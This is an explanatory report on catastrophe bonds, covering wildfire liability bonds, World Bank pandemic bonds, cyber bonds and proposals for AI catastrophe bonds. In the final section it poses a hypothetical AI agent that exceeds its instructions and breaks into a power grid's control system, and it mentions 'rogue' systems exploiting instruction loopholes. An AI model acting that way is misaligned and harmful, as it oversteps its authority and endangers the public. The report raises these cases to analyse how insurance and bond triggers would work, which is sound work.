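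Even the full $18 billion may run out. A study required by the same law estimated that a fund would need $36 billion for a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. The study's options included a state-run liability insurance program for utilities, changes to utility liability and a way to pay victims faster.

California's lawmakers ended their 2026 session without passing a long-term wildfire reform (finanzen.at, *Edison International*, 2026). Edison's chief executive warned that delay into 2027 would be costly (DiGangi, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*, 2026). He has an interest in the outcome, but lenders do charge more when they do not know who will pay for the next fire.

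### Avalon Re

An earlier bond, Avalon Re, covered liability before Cal Phoenix Re did. Oil Casualty Insurance, a Bermuda mutual that insures oil and gas companies, sponsored the $405 million bond in July 2005. It covered the mutual's accumulated losses over three years from its members' liability for injuries and property damage around the world. It excluded terrorism, war and gradual pollution such as asbestos, according to Canadian Underwriter (2005).

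Avalon Re paid 90% of losses above $300 million through three classes of $135 million each. The riskiest, Class C, paid first. Each class's $135 million was 90% of a $150 million layer of losses, so Class C covered the layer from $300 million to $450 million and Class B covered the next $150 million.

Within weeks, Hurricane Katrina damaged an oil storage tank belonging to one of the mutual's members, and the mutual recorded the largest loss its policy allowed for the resulting spill. The rating agency Fitch downgraded Classes B and C in March 2006 (Insurance Journal, 2006). Explosions at the Buncefield oil depot in England and in a New York steam pipe led to more claims.

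The bond was due to end in June 2008, but the mutual did not yet know what it owed. The contract let it extend the bond by three months at a time, up to eight times, and it did so repeatedly. In August 2009 it offered to buy back some Class B notes for up to $850 per $1,000 of principal, more than other buyers were then paying, according to Artemis' *Oil Casualty Insurance Ltd. wants to buy back Avalon Re notes* (2009).

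Artemis' *Avalon Re Ltd* gives the final count of covered losses as $314.1 million, of which $297 million came from Buncefield and $17.1 million from the steam pipe. The Katrina spill, which had caused the first downgrade, does not appear in that count. Investors owed 90% of the $14.1 million above the attachment point:

0.9 × ($314.1 million − $300 million) = $12.69 million.

This was about 3% of the bond, and all of it fell on Class C. Losses never came near Class B, but its investors had to wait more than a year past the original end date. Those who accepted the mutual's offer to buy them out gave up at least 15% of their principal. The mutual handled the claims, so it presumably knew more about the likely losses than any investor did.

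### Why liability bonds stayed rare

Avalon Re and Cal Phoenix Re are only two deals, and both had bad luck early, but their histories help explain why few others followed.

Liability claims are slow to settle, but the delay matters much more for some losses than for others. PG&E said its final liability for the Camp Fire might take years to establish, according to Artemis, but investors could see almost immediately that it would far exceed $1.75 billion if PG&E was responsible. Avalon Re's losses ended up just above its attachment point, so modest changes in the claims decided whether investors lost anything. A bond might therefore be easier to settle after an enormous accident than after a moderately large one.

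Slow claims also trap collateral. A bond's sponsor usually wants to keep the whole principal in the account until it knows its losses, and investors cannot use that money elsewhere in the meantime. A reinsurer can instead estimate what it owes, hold a reserve and continue to sell other cover. Suppose an investor holds $10 million of a bond with a 7.5% spread, and the sponsor keeps the principal for an extra two years without paying the spread. The investor forgoes $1.5 million that a similar bond might have paid, even if the sponsor later returns all the principal.

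Disputed causation is the hardest problem to design around. What a home insurer owes its customers doesn't depend on who started the fire, but a liability bond's payout can't be determined until there is an investigation, a settlement or a judgment. Until then, the bond's price is partly a guess about the law. When Plenum marked down its fund in 2018, investors who sold their stakes at that price would have lost money if investigators had later cleared PG&E.

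Investors do accept wildfire risk. In 2025, insurers issued more than $5 billion of catastrophe bonds with some exposure to wildfire, more than twice the amount in 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Bonds Linked to Wildfires Lose ‘Once Untouchable’ Status* (2025). When an insurer's bond covers property damage, investors don't have to consider who was at fault for the fire.

In 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power sponsored a $100 million wildfire bond that pays according to the insurance industry's losses, weighted by county. Walkers' *Advised the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power on a US$100m* (2025) describes it as the utility's third catastrophe bond. With an index of this kind, nobody has to establish who caused a fire, but the utility bears basis risk because losses from fires that others started also count.

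## Pandemics and cyberattacks: bonds on risks with little loss history

Wildfires and hurricanes happen often enough to give modellers a long record of losses. Severe pandemics are much rarer, and no cyberattack has yet cost insurers nearly as much as a major hurricane. Investors have still bought bonds on both risks, relying on models where loss data is lacking. Investors in an AI bond would also have to rely on models in this way.

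### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In June 2017 the World Bank launched the first bonds to transfer the pandemic risk of low-income countries to investors. They backed the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF), which would send money to the world's poorest countries during an outbreak. Japan and Germany paid the premiums. According to Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017), the aim was to deliver money much faster than during the 2014 Ebola crisis in West Africa.

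The World Bank sold $320 million of bonds in two classes and $105 million of swaps, which are contracts that transfer the same risk without a bond. The coupons below come from the World Bank (2017). The modelled figures and payout limits come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112* (2017).

| Term | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
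| Diseases covered | New flu viruses, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean Congo fever |
| Modelled chance of any loss | 4.92% a year | 9.44% a year |
| Expected loss | 3.57% a year | 7.74% a year |
| Coupon | Libor + 6.5% | Libor + 11.1% |
| Risk spread | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| Multiple | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Most that a coronavirus could cost investors | 16.67% of principal | 100% of principal |

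In both classes, the risk spread is 0.4 percentage points higher than the margin over Libor, which was a benchmark interest rate. This is presumably because the World Bank, which had a top credit rating, paid slightly less than Libor to use the principal.

These multiples were very low for a new kind of risk. PG&E had paid a multiple of 7.4 for its wildfire bond, though bonds with a small expected loss usually have higher multiples. Demand was so strong that the World Bank could cut the spreads while selling the bonds. Pension funds bought 42% of Class B.

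### Four conditions for a payout

The bonds had a parametric trigger based on the World Health Organization's counts of cases and deaths, and an outbreak had to meet several conditions at once before they paid out.

To trigger a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds, an outbreak had to kill enough people. Austin County News Online gives the Class A threshold as more than 2,500 deaths in one country. For Ebola, the Class B payout rose in steps with the number of deaths. The disease also had to cause at least 20 deaths in a second country. According to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, the outbreak had to last a minimum length of time. The number of new cases also had to be growing, and the calculation counted only countries that borrow from the World Bank.

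AIR Worldwide, the firm that counted the tornado losses for Mariah Re, built the risk model and later checked whether each outbreak met the conditions.

Strict payout conditions make a bond cheaper because investors charge less when a payout is less likely. They also increase basis risk, which soon became a problem for the PEF.

An Ebola outbreak began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and lasted into 2020. By December 2018, deaths had passed the level for a 30% payout on Class B, which would have released $28.5 million. By June 2019 almost 1,400 people had died, enough for a 60% payout of $57 million. But the bonds also required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The disease first spread to Uganda that month and killed only a handful of people there, so the bonds paid nothing.

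The PEF could still help in such cases through a cash window that did not depend on the bonds. Germany provided the first €50 million for it.

### COVID-19

COVID-19 fairly quickly met the conditions on deaths and spread. By February 26, 2020, it had killed 2,715 people in China, and a day later Iran's government reported the country's 26th death. By March 2, some brokers were seeking bids of only 5 cents on the dollar for Class B.

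The growth condition took longer to confirm. On April 9, Artemis' sources said AIR had found that growth was not yet positive, probably because the calculation included China, where a sharp fall in new cases outweighed the increases elsewhere. AIR recalculated on April 17 and found that growth had turned positive on March 31.

Class B investors lost all their principal, and Class A investors lost a sixth of theirs.

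| Source | Class A | Class B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds | $37.5 million | $95 million | $132.5 million |
| Swaps | $8.34 million | $55 million | $63.34 million |
| Total | $45.84 million | $150 million | $195.84 million |

The World Bank expected to start distributing the money in early May, more than two months after Iran's 26th death.

### Was the PEF a bad deal?

Critics said the money was too little and came too late, and that donors should have given it directly to poor countries instead of paying investors.

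The complaint about lateness is strong because the World Bank had promoted the PEF as a way to pay for the early response to an outbreak, when a little money might stop it from spreading. A trigger that requires deaths in two countries is too late for that. The Bank's best reply is that COVID-19 reached the poorest countries late. On March 31 they had about 4,650 confirmed cases, less than 1% of the world total, so the money reached them fairly early in their own epidemics. That reply doesn't apply to Ebola, which had killed almost 1,400 people in a country the PEF was supposed to serve.

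There was also too little money. The worst pandemic in a century triggered the payout of only 46% of the $425 million, because most of Class A could pay out only for flu.

Donors got back more than they paid, which makes the complaint about cost weaker than it looks. At these spreads, the two classes of bonds cost $26.5 million a year, or about $79 million over three years, and they released $132.5 million. That result was partly luck. The modeled average payout was $15.4 million a year, so donors could expect to pay about $1.72 for each dollar that came back. Direct grants would avoid that extra cost. The argument for paying it is that governments often find money only once a crisis has begun, a pattern that the World Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, called a "cycle of panic and neglect".

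AIR modeled a 9.44% yearly chance of a Class B loss, or about 26% over three years, so the payout is not evidence that its model was wrong. One outbreak in three years provides very little evidence about whether the true yearly chance was 5% or 20%.

### Insurers turn to investors for cyber risk

The first cyber bonds came from insurers that already sold cyber cover and worried about one event hitting many customers. Pain (2024), in *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, reports that worldwide cyber insurance premiums rose from less than $1.5 billion in 2013 to about $15 billion in 2023. Insurers pass around half of those premiums to reinsurers, a far larger share than in other kinds of insurance, and ten reinsurers provide over 80% of the capacity. Those ten don't want to take on much more cyber risk from one another.

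Beazley, a London insurer that specializes in cyber cover, sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond in January 2023, a one-year private deal for $45 million. Locke Lord's *A New Type of ILS Investment* (2023) explains that investors would pay for Beazley's losses above $300 million from a single event. Two more sales that year brought the total to $81.5 million.

In the last quarter of 2023, four insurers sold cyber bonds under Rule 144A, a US rule that lets large institutions resell securities to one another. Some funds can buy only securities they can resell. The table covers 144A cyber bonds up to the end of 2025, with figures from Pain and four Artemis pages: *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*, *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* and *Beazley targets more than doubling of PoleStar Re 2024-3 cyber cat bond*.

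| Sponsor and bond | Sold | Size | Trigger | Expected loss | Spread | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXIS, Long Walk Re | Nov 2023 | $75 million | Indemnity | – | 9.75% | – |
| Chubb, East Lane Re VII | Dec 2023 | $150 million | Indemnity | About 1.4% | 9.25% | 6.7 |
| Swiss Re, Matterhorn Re | Dec 2023 | $50 million | Industry-loss index | – | 12% | – |
| Beazley, PoleStar Re (three bonds) | Dec 2023 to Sep 2024 | $510 million | Indemnity | 1.15% on average | 12.25% on average | 10.7 |
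| Beazley, PoleStar Re 2026-1, Class A | Dec 2025 | $140 million | Indemnity | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| Beazley, PoleStar Re 2026-1, Class B | Dec 2025 | $100 million | Indemnity | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| Beazley, PoleStar Re 2026-1, Class C | Dec 2025 | $60 million | Indemnity | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |
| Chubb, East Lane Re VII 2026-1 | Late 2025 | $150 million | Total losses over a year | – | – | 5.4 |

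The expected loss for Chubb's first bond is its spread divided by its multiple.

Hannover Re tried a parametric trigger in April 2024 with a private $13.75 million bond called Cumulus Re. It pays according to how long a major US cloud provider's regional services are down. This avoids arguments about policy wording, but the bond covers only one kind of event.

Almost all the other bonds pay only if a single event is large enough. Most of the early 144A bonds start paying only after the sponsor's losses reach a threshold of $500 million or more. Investors wanted to cover rare, extreme events and did not want their collateral tied up by disputes over routine claims. Chubb's 2025 bond was the first under Rule 144A to add up losses from several events in a year, which protects an insurer against a run of medium-sized attacks.

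### How much more cyber cover costs

The first cyber bonds had an average multiple of over 8. Pain compares this with about 4 for other hard-to-model risks, such as meteorite strikes and volcanic eruptions.

Prices have since fallen. The average multiple across Beazley's bonds dropped from 10.7 to 6.8, partly because the 2025 bond has a higher expected loss and riskier bonds tend to have lower multiples. But the spread minus the expected loss also fell by a third, from 11.1 points to 7.4. Chubb's multiple dropped too, even though its new bond gave broader protection.

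Gallagher Securities, which helps arrange cyber bonds, told clients that the extra charge for novelty had disappeared. AM Best, a credit rating agency, was less sure. It noted that cyber multiples were still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property catastrophe bonds, and that lower prices might reflect how open Beazley and Chubb had been about their business, in which case a new sponsor might have to pay more.

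Comparing averages overstates the gap somewhat, because many property bonds have much higher expected losses than cyber bonds. Artemis compares cyber bonds with property bonds that have similar expected losses, and still finds that the cyber bonds have meaningfully higher multiples.

At Beazley's 2024 prices, investors would have lost money on average only if the true expected loss was more than ten times the modelled figure. For the pandemic bonds, the break-even point was less than twice the modelled figure.

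Investors can charge too little for taking on a new kind of risk. Pain compared the first two dedicated wildfire bonds, including Cal Phoenix Re, with other bonds sold in the second half of 2018, and found that investors had demanded almost no extra return for the novelty. He suggests they thought they understood what drove wildfire losses, but the Camp Fire came within months.

### The market in late 2026

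By the end of 2025 there were $1.235 billion of 144A cyber bonds, about 2% of all catastrophe bonds. That was roughly equal to one month of global cyber insurance premiums in 2023.

The total has probably fallen since. The four bonds from late 2023, worth $415 million, ran for about two years, and Artemis expected sponsors not to renew some of them. Without those four, and without new sales, about $820 million would remain. Reinsurance News puts Beazley's share at $670 million, which would be more than four-fifths of the remaining market. Some bonds also combine cyber risk with property risk, a practice that Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026) describes as increasingly common among sponsors.

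Beazley sought at least $200 million more in November 2026, according to Artemis' *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (2026). Its $160 million bond from May 2024 was due to end around then.

A market this dependent on one sponsor could shrink quickly. Zurich, a much larger insurer, has just bought Beazley, and the rating agency AM Best expects Zurich to offer Beazley's subsidiaries significant reinsurance from 2027. Beazley may then need less money from investors, though it was still selling a bond in the week AM Best published that view.

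There is little other pressure for the cyber bond market to grow, because reinsurers currently have plenty of capacity for cyber risk and many companies still don't buy cyber insurance. The whole catastrophe bond market had reached $67.6 billion by late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer* (2026), so investors have money for this kind of bond.

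### Modelling an event that has not happened

Cyber modellers have no record of catastrophes to extrapolate from, so they estimate losses from invented events. They imagine the failure of something many companies share, such as a cloud provider or an operating system. They estimate how many of the insurer's customers depend on it, how long the failure would last and what it would cost each of them, then apply the policy terms. Experts judge how likely the event is in a given year. Repeating this for many events gives an expected loss.

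In a simplified example, an insurer has 10,000 customers, 3,000 of whom rely on the same cloud provider. Its bond covers losses from $600 million to $1 billion, the same range as Class B of Beazley's 2025 bond. The modeller estimates a 1% chance each year of a long outage.

| Average insured cost per affected customer | Insurer's loss | Share of bond lost | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
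| $200,000 | $600 million | 0 | 0 |
| $250,000 | $750 million | 37.5% | 0.375% |
| $300,000 | $900 million | 75% | 0.75% |

Raising the estimated cost per customer by 20%, from $250,000 to $300,000, doubles the expected loss, while lowering it by 20% reduces the expected loss to zero. Raising the chance of an outage from 1% to 2% would double the expected loss at any given cost per customer. Nobody has enough data to rule out differences of this size, so two careful modellers could easily disagree about the expected loss by a factor of two or more.

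Beazley dealt with this by giving investors two analyses of the risk. The modelling firm RMS produced the official figures for Beazley's first 144A bond, and Beazley paid for a second analysis from CyberCube, a competitor of RMS. Sponsors of property bonds rarely pay for a second analysis. Both firms had Beazley's detailed underwriting data, but a second model is only a limited check if both models rely on similar expert guesses about events that nobody has seen.

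Cyber losses may be limited because cloud providers run their systems differently from region to region, which makes a worldwide outage less likely, and because companies can usually restore their data after an attack. But unlike hurricanes, attackers adapt to new defences, so the chance of a given attack may change from year to year.

Beazley, the broker Gallagher Re and the reinsurer Munich Re have built a free model of extreme malware attacks, in which users can enter their own assumptions. Moneycab's *Beazley, Gallagher Re und Munich Re erweitern Modell zur Bewertung von Cyberrisiken* reports that they extended it in December 2026 to cover losses at companies whose suppliers have been hit. Policies vary widely in how they treat these losses, so the same attack could cost two insurers very different amounts. The model makes the assumptions easier to compare and test, but it doesn't make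 up for the lack of loss history.

Investors also have little evidence of how a cyber catastrophe would affect their other assets. Catastrophe bonds appeal to pension funds partly because an earthquake seldom moves the stock market for long. Past cyber incidents haven't moved it much either, according to an analysis by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter that Pain cites. But none of those incidents was a catastrophe of the kind the bonds cover. A very large attack could hurt many companies at once, so an insurer could face many claims together and an investor could lose money on stocks and the bonds at the same time.

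### War, infrastructure and the CrowdStrike outage

An indemnity bond pays only for losses the sponsor has insured, and cyber policies don't cover some of the worst losses. Insurers generally exclude attacks directed by a government, and most policies also exclude attacks on critical national infrastructure such as power grids.

These exclusions make cyber risk easier to insure but create disputes. It can be very hard to prove that a government was behind an attack. Insurers don't agree on what counts as critical infrastructure, and their policy wordings differ. Pain found that these differences strongly deterred investors, who could not be sure which losses their bond would cover. An infrastructure failure might also lead to claims on property or other policies even though the cyber policy excludes it.

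The exclusions leave the same kind of gap as the nuclear and biological exclusions in terrorism insurance. Victims of a state-backed attack on a power grid could get nothing from a cyber bond, however large the bond was.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The outage was the first big test of the 144A bonds. Some investors had not realized that an accident could cause a loss, and it was unclear at first how the bonds would treat business interruption claims under other kinds of policy.

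That December, Pain thought the outage was unlikely to trigger any of the bonds. Most would have needed a single sponsor to lose at least $500 million. The outage helped investors by making them read the contracts more closely, but it provided hardly any evidence about the chance of a loss large enough to trigger the bonds.

### Did cyber insurance make anyone safer?

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on expanding cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would use their claims data to learn which security measures worked and then charge less to companies that adopted them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that this mostly did not happen and that AI insurance is likely to fail in the same way.

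They put much of the blame on missing data. US companies had to report thefts of personal information but could keep most other attacks secret, and many did. Even insurers' claims files often lacked details of what had gone wrong. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that the lawyers that insurers provide after an attack sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, in case the victims' lawyers obtain the file.

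The data insurers did have went out of date. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, which suggests they had been charging far too little.

Insurers also struggled to tell how careful their customers were. They usually sent a long questionnaire instead of testing a company's systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts lacked it. An insurer that insisted on proper testing risked losing the customer to a less demanding competitor. So most insurers set premiums largely by revenue and industry. As in Shavell's case of the insurer that cannot observe care, a company that improved its security saved little or nothing on its premium.

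Multi-factor authentication is a good counterexample for defenders of insurance. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness about cyber risk with making it standard practice, and Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers sometimes demanded it. An insurer can refuse to cover companies that lack a basic safeguard even if it cannot price the finer differences between them. This helps, but much less than participants in the 2012 meeting had hoped, and it depends on insurers knowing which safeguards matter. There is still little agreement on which ones matter for advanced AI.

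A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff on the website of the Institute for Law & AI leaves open whether insurers will spread good practice in AI or their checks will turn into box-ticking. Its author works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, so he has an interest in the first outcome.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, many of whose contributors come from insurers or AI companies, accepts that insurers could repeat the mistakes of cyber insurance and that past claims will be a poor guide to fast-changing AI systems. It proposes that insurers test the systems directly, much as security firms attack a client's network to find its weak points, and use the scores in setting premiums. It also calls for a shared database of incidents and compulsory reporting of severe ones. As a precedent, it cites Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the hazards of electricity.

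Both sides want governments to make companies report incidents, but they disagree about whether insurers would pay for serious testing without being forced to. The history of cyber insurance supports Schwarcz and Wolff. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify customers' security.

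Cyber insurers sometimes resist competitive pressure. Beazley deliberately cut back its US cyber business as prices fell and threats grew, according to City AM's *Profit slides as Beazley eyes Bermuda amid Zurich £8bn takeover* (2026). Declining underpriced business protects the insurer, but it doesn't make customers safer if a competitor insures them at the lower price.

Nuclear insurers pool their cover, so reactor owners cannot turn to a competing insurer, and there are few enough plants for the pool to inspect each one. AI developers are also few, but they could still shop around for cover unless insurers agreed to pool it or the law required them to.

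Bond investors are even further from the companies whose security they depend on. They rely on Beazley to choose and check its customers, and they price its bonds on the modelled losses of the whole portfolio. If one customer spends more on security, those modelled losses barely change, so the bond's spread gives that customer little reason to do so.

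## Proposals for AI catastrophe bonds

Under the main proposals for AI catastrophe bonds, AI developers would sponsor the bonds themselves, at a price that depends on how safe each developer appears to be. Cyber catastrophe bonds, by contrast, have an insurer between the investors and the companies whose risk the investors take on.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) suggested catastrophe bonds as a way for insurers to pass AI risk to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) set out a fuller plan with prices. Weil is a law professor who studies liability for catastrophic AI risk. Reti is co-founder and chief executive of Exona Lab, a start-up that quantifies AI risk, so he has a financial interest in a market that would need a lot of that work.

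### Developers as sponsors

The plan copies the structure of Mariah Re, a tornado bond, but the sponsor is an AI developer instead of an insurer and the trigger is a defined AI catastrophe.

Each developer's coupon would combine a base rate with a surcharge based on the developer's safety practices. The surcharge would depend on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score for each developer, much like a credit rating. Reti and Weil think an industry consortium or a standards body could build the index from the work of groups that already test AI systems or audit their developers, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers would have to publish risk data and admit outside auditors, which Reti and Weil count as a benefit in itself.

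Most catastrophe bond sponsors pay a fixed price, but a developer that became careless in the second year would pay more that year.

Reti and Weil expect some developers to want this cover anyway, since several already face lawsuits over their chatbots. Some evidence supports this. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned in the registration statement for its share sale that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The head of Testudo, an AI insurer, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. He sells such insurance, so he may be optimistic about demand.

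They also suggest that regulators could license only developers that carry a minimum amount of bond cover. Shavell's argument for compulsory insurance applies, because much of the coupon would pay for losses that a judgment-proof developer would never bear. But if investors refused to buy a developer's bond, the regulator would have to waive the rule or shut the developer down.

### What $50 million a year would buy

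Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year. They calculate the coupon by adding the expected loss to a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6 times the expected loss:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%, and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%.

They then suppose that five developers each pay about $10 million a year, which they consider plausible because leading developers already spend hundreds of millions on safety research and compliance. Dividing the total by the coupon gives the amount of cover:

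$50 million ÷ 14% = $357 million, and $50 million ÷ 10% = $500 million.

Reti and Weil define the risk multiple differently from the usual way. Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and ILS average multiple by year* divides the whole spread by the expected loss, whereas Reti and Weil multiply the expected loss by 4 to 6 and then add the expected loss again to get the coupon. For an expected loss of 2%, their coupon is 10% to 14%, which is a multiple of 5 to 7 as usually defined. Almost all of that is above the historical range of roughly 2 to 5 that they take from Artemis' data and compare with their 4 to 6. If they had meant a usual multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon would be 8% to 12% and the same $50 million would buy $417 million to $625 million of coverage.

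The expected loss makes a bigger difference. Most new catastrophe bonds have an expected loss between 1% and 3% (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond market breadth expands*), so 2% is ordinary. For AI, however, 2% is an assumption that isn't based on any model. The table keeps the multiple at 5 to 7 and changes only the expected loss.

| Expected loss | Coupon | Cover for $50 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% to 7% | $714 million to $1 billion |
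| 2% | 10% to 14% | $357 million to $500 million |
| 5% | 25% to 35% | $143 million to $200 million |

The top row probably overstates the cover, because investors usually want higher multiples on safer bonds. Beazley paid a multiple of 8.5 on its safest cyber notes in 2025. At that multiple, $50 million would buy $588 million of cover with a 1% expected loss.

Investors might also charge less than Reti and Weil assume. In 2026 the insurer AXA XL sponsored a $67.5 million bond called Galileo Re, which Artemis describes as the first in this format to cover a sponsor for US terrorism. Its spread was 6%, only 2.8 times its expected loss of 2.16%. At that spread, $50 million would buy $833 million of cover, though Galileo Re's investors had a terrorism model to rely on.

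The proposal does not specify whether the five developers would share one bond. If they did, the first catastrophe could exhaust it and leave the other four developers uncovered, as one fire can exhaust California's Wildfire Fund. If all five are equally risky, a 2% expected loss on a shared bond would imply that each developer causes a catastrophe large enough to exhaust it only about once in 250 years. If each developer had its own bond, $10 million a year would buy only $71 million to $100 million of coverage.

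Reti and Weil call their estimate a minimum and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. At their prices, $3 billion of cover would cost developers $300 million to $420 million a year, and $5 billion would cost $500 million to $700 million.

The smaller amount should not be hard to sell if investors like the terms. Investors had bought more than $20 billion of new catastrophe bonds in 2026 by mid-November, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026).

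A bond of this size might not add much. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that, according to an executive at the broker Aon, insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from a single company, which is about the size of the whole proposed pool. But insurers may not be willing to sell that much cover, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models stops at $50 million. A bond would be most useful for losses above whatever insurance a developer can get, but Reti and Weil do not say how large a loss would have to be before theirs paid out.

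### AI Risk Bonds

*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar bond for present-day systems. The paper focuses on "rogue behavior", such as a system that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving confident false answers, and deliberately leaves aside whether AI could threaten humanity. Insurers would cover predictable failures, and the bonds would cover unpredictable ones.

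Investors' principal would sit in escrow, an account that neither side controls, and go to the victims if a defined bad outcome occurred. Papyshev and colleagues acknowledge that a bond like this does not pool risks as insurance does, so a developer might as well set aside its own money. They answer that an insurer might be insolvent just when victims need it, while money in escrow is already set aside.

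Their model links the return that investors demand to what they believe about the system. It treats the system's impact as a random number that can be good or bad. Investors think the impact will average μ, with uncertainty s around that average, and they lose everything if it falls to a threshold τ or below. If impacts follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve), the chance of losing everything is

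p = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)).

Investors can instead buy a safe asset that returns r for each dollar. The bond has to offer enough to make both choices equally attractive. Solving the model for the extra return gives

R − r = (1/a) × ln[ (1 − p) / (1 − p e^(ar)) ],

where R is the bond's return if it survives and a measures how much investors dislike risk. Here are some invented numbers, with a threshold of −8, a safe return of 1.04 and a equal to 1.

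| | Average impact (μ) | Uncertainty (s) | Chance of loss | Extra return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0 | 2 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Safer system | 2 | 2 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Same system, better disclosure | 0 | 1.6 | 0.7% | 1.2% |

A developer can lower its costs either by making the system safer or by making it easier to understand. Papyshev and colleagues present both as good incentives. The second is weaker than it looks, because the model assumes that disclosure reduces uncertainty without changing the average. Real disclosures can contain bad news, and a developer that chooses what to disclose has a reason to leave it out. The formula depends entirely on what investors believe, so reassuring them has the same effect on the price whether or not the reassurance is justified.

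The other assumptions, fairly standard for a simple model, are that the market is competitive, investors dislike risk, and a typical investor puts all her money into either the bond or the safe asset. Real investors spread their money over many bonds, which reduces the return they need. Papyshev and colleagues say their two results also hold for other distributions, though the size of the extra return would change.

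A more serious limitation is that the bond's price depends on the chance of crossing the threshold and not on how much harm lies beyond it, because investors can lose only their principal. The developers of two systems equally likely to cross the threshold would have to pay investors the same extra return, even if one system could cause $1 billion of harm and the other $1 trillion. The investors' liability is limited, as a judgment-proof developer's is, so neither has a financial reason to care about the difference.

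Papyshev and colleagues propose that developers write their own triggers, because they doubt that any regulator could list every way an AI system might go wrong. They expect investors to demand a higher return from a developer whose trigger is vague or too narrow. This seems right for vague triggers, but investors lose money when a trigger is met, so they should prefer a narrow one. In the paper's own model, a threshold that is harder to reach lowers the return investors require. Investors' preference for narrow triggers was also a problem with the World Bank's pandemic bonds. Someone other than the investors would have to make sure that the trigger covers the harms victims suffer.

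The paper's examples of harm are also small for a catastrophe bond. In one, a Brazilian court awarded about $4,000 to a man whom Google's chatbot had wrongly identified as the owner of a betting site. Catastrophe bonds suit rare, large losses, so a bond for present-day errors would probably have to cover the total of many claims over a year or more.

### One attack on a power grid, three triggers

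Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger: court awards, measured events and an index of losses across the industry. They expect the market to find out which works best. A hypothetical incident roughly illustrates how each would work.

Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent, built on a developer's model, to maintain software. The agent exceeds its instructions and enters a regional power company's control system through a flaw the company had left unpatched. It cuts off power to 1.1 million customers. Most get it back within 60 hours, and all within 80. The losses come to $4 billion, of which insurers pay $1.5 billion. The developer has sponsored a $500 million bond.

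| Trigger | What the contract requires | What the bond pays | Likely timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Awards against the developer above $1 billion, covered dollar for dollar up to $1.5 billion | $500 million if the court blames the developer for 40% of the losses | Perhaps six years | People who win in court |
| Measured event | An agent acts without authorization and cuts off 1 million customers for 72 hours | $500 million or nothing, depending on the wording | A few months | The developer, unless the contract names a victims' fund |
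| Industry loss index | Insured losses from AI above $1 billion in a year, covered dollar for dollar up to $1.5 billion | Anything from nothing to $500 million | A few months, or longer if the total is disputed | The developer, or all the developers that share the bond |

If the payout depends on a court award, the developer, the contractor and the power company would each argue that the others were mostly at fault. A 40% share of the blame would make the developer liable for $1.6 billion, enough to exhaust the bond. With a 30% share, it would be liable for $1.2 billion and the bond would pay $200 million. Between 25% and 37.5%, each additional percentage point of the developer's share moves $40 million from investors to victims. Businesses whose own property was undamaged might recover nothing, as in the Dali case.

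The developer would probably prefer to settle. If settlements don't count toward the bond's trigger, it has a reason to keep litigating while its victims wait. If they do count, it can settle too generously with the bond investors' money, so someone would have to review the settlements, as the administrator of California's Wildfire Fund does. The bond might also expire before the last appeal is decided.

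Basing payment on a measured event avoids the question of blame but requires very careful wording. The developer would point out that the attack cut off 1.1 million customers and the outage lasted 80 hours. Investors would reply that far fewer than 1 million were still without power at the 72nd hour. Both sides would hire lawyers because $500 million would depend on the answer. The dispute would be less expensive if the contract paid in steps, based on how many customers lost power and how long each went without it.

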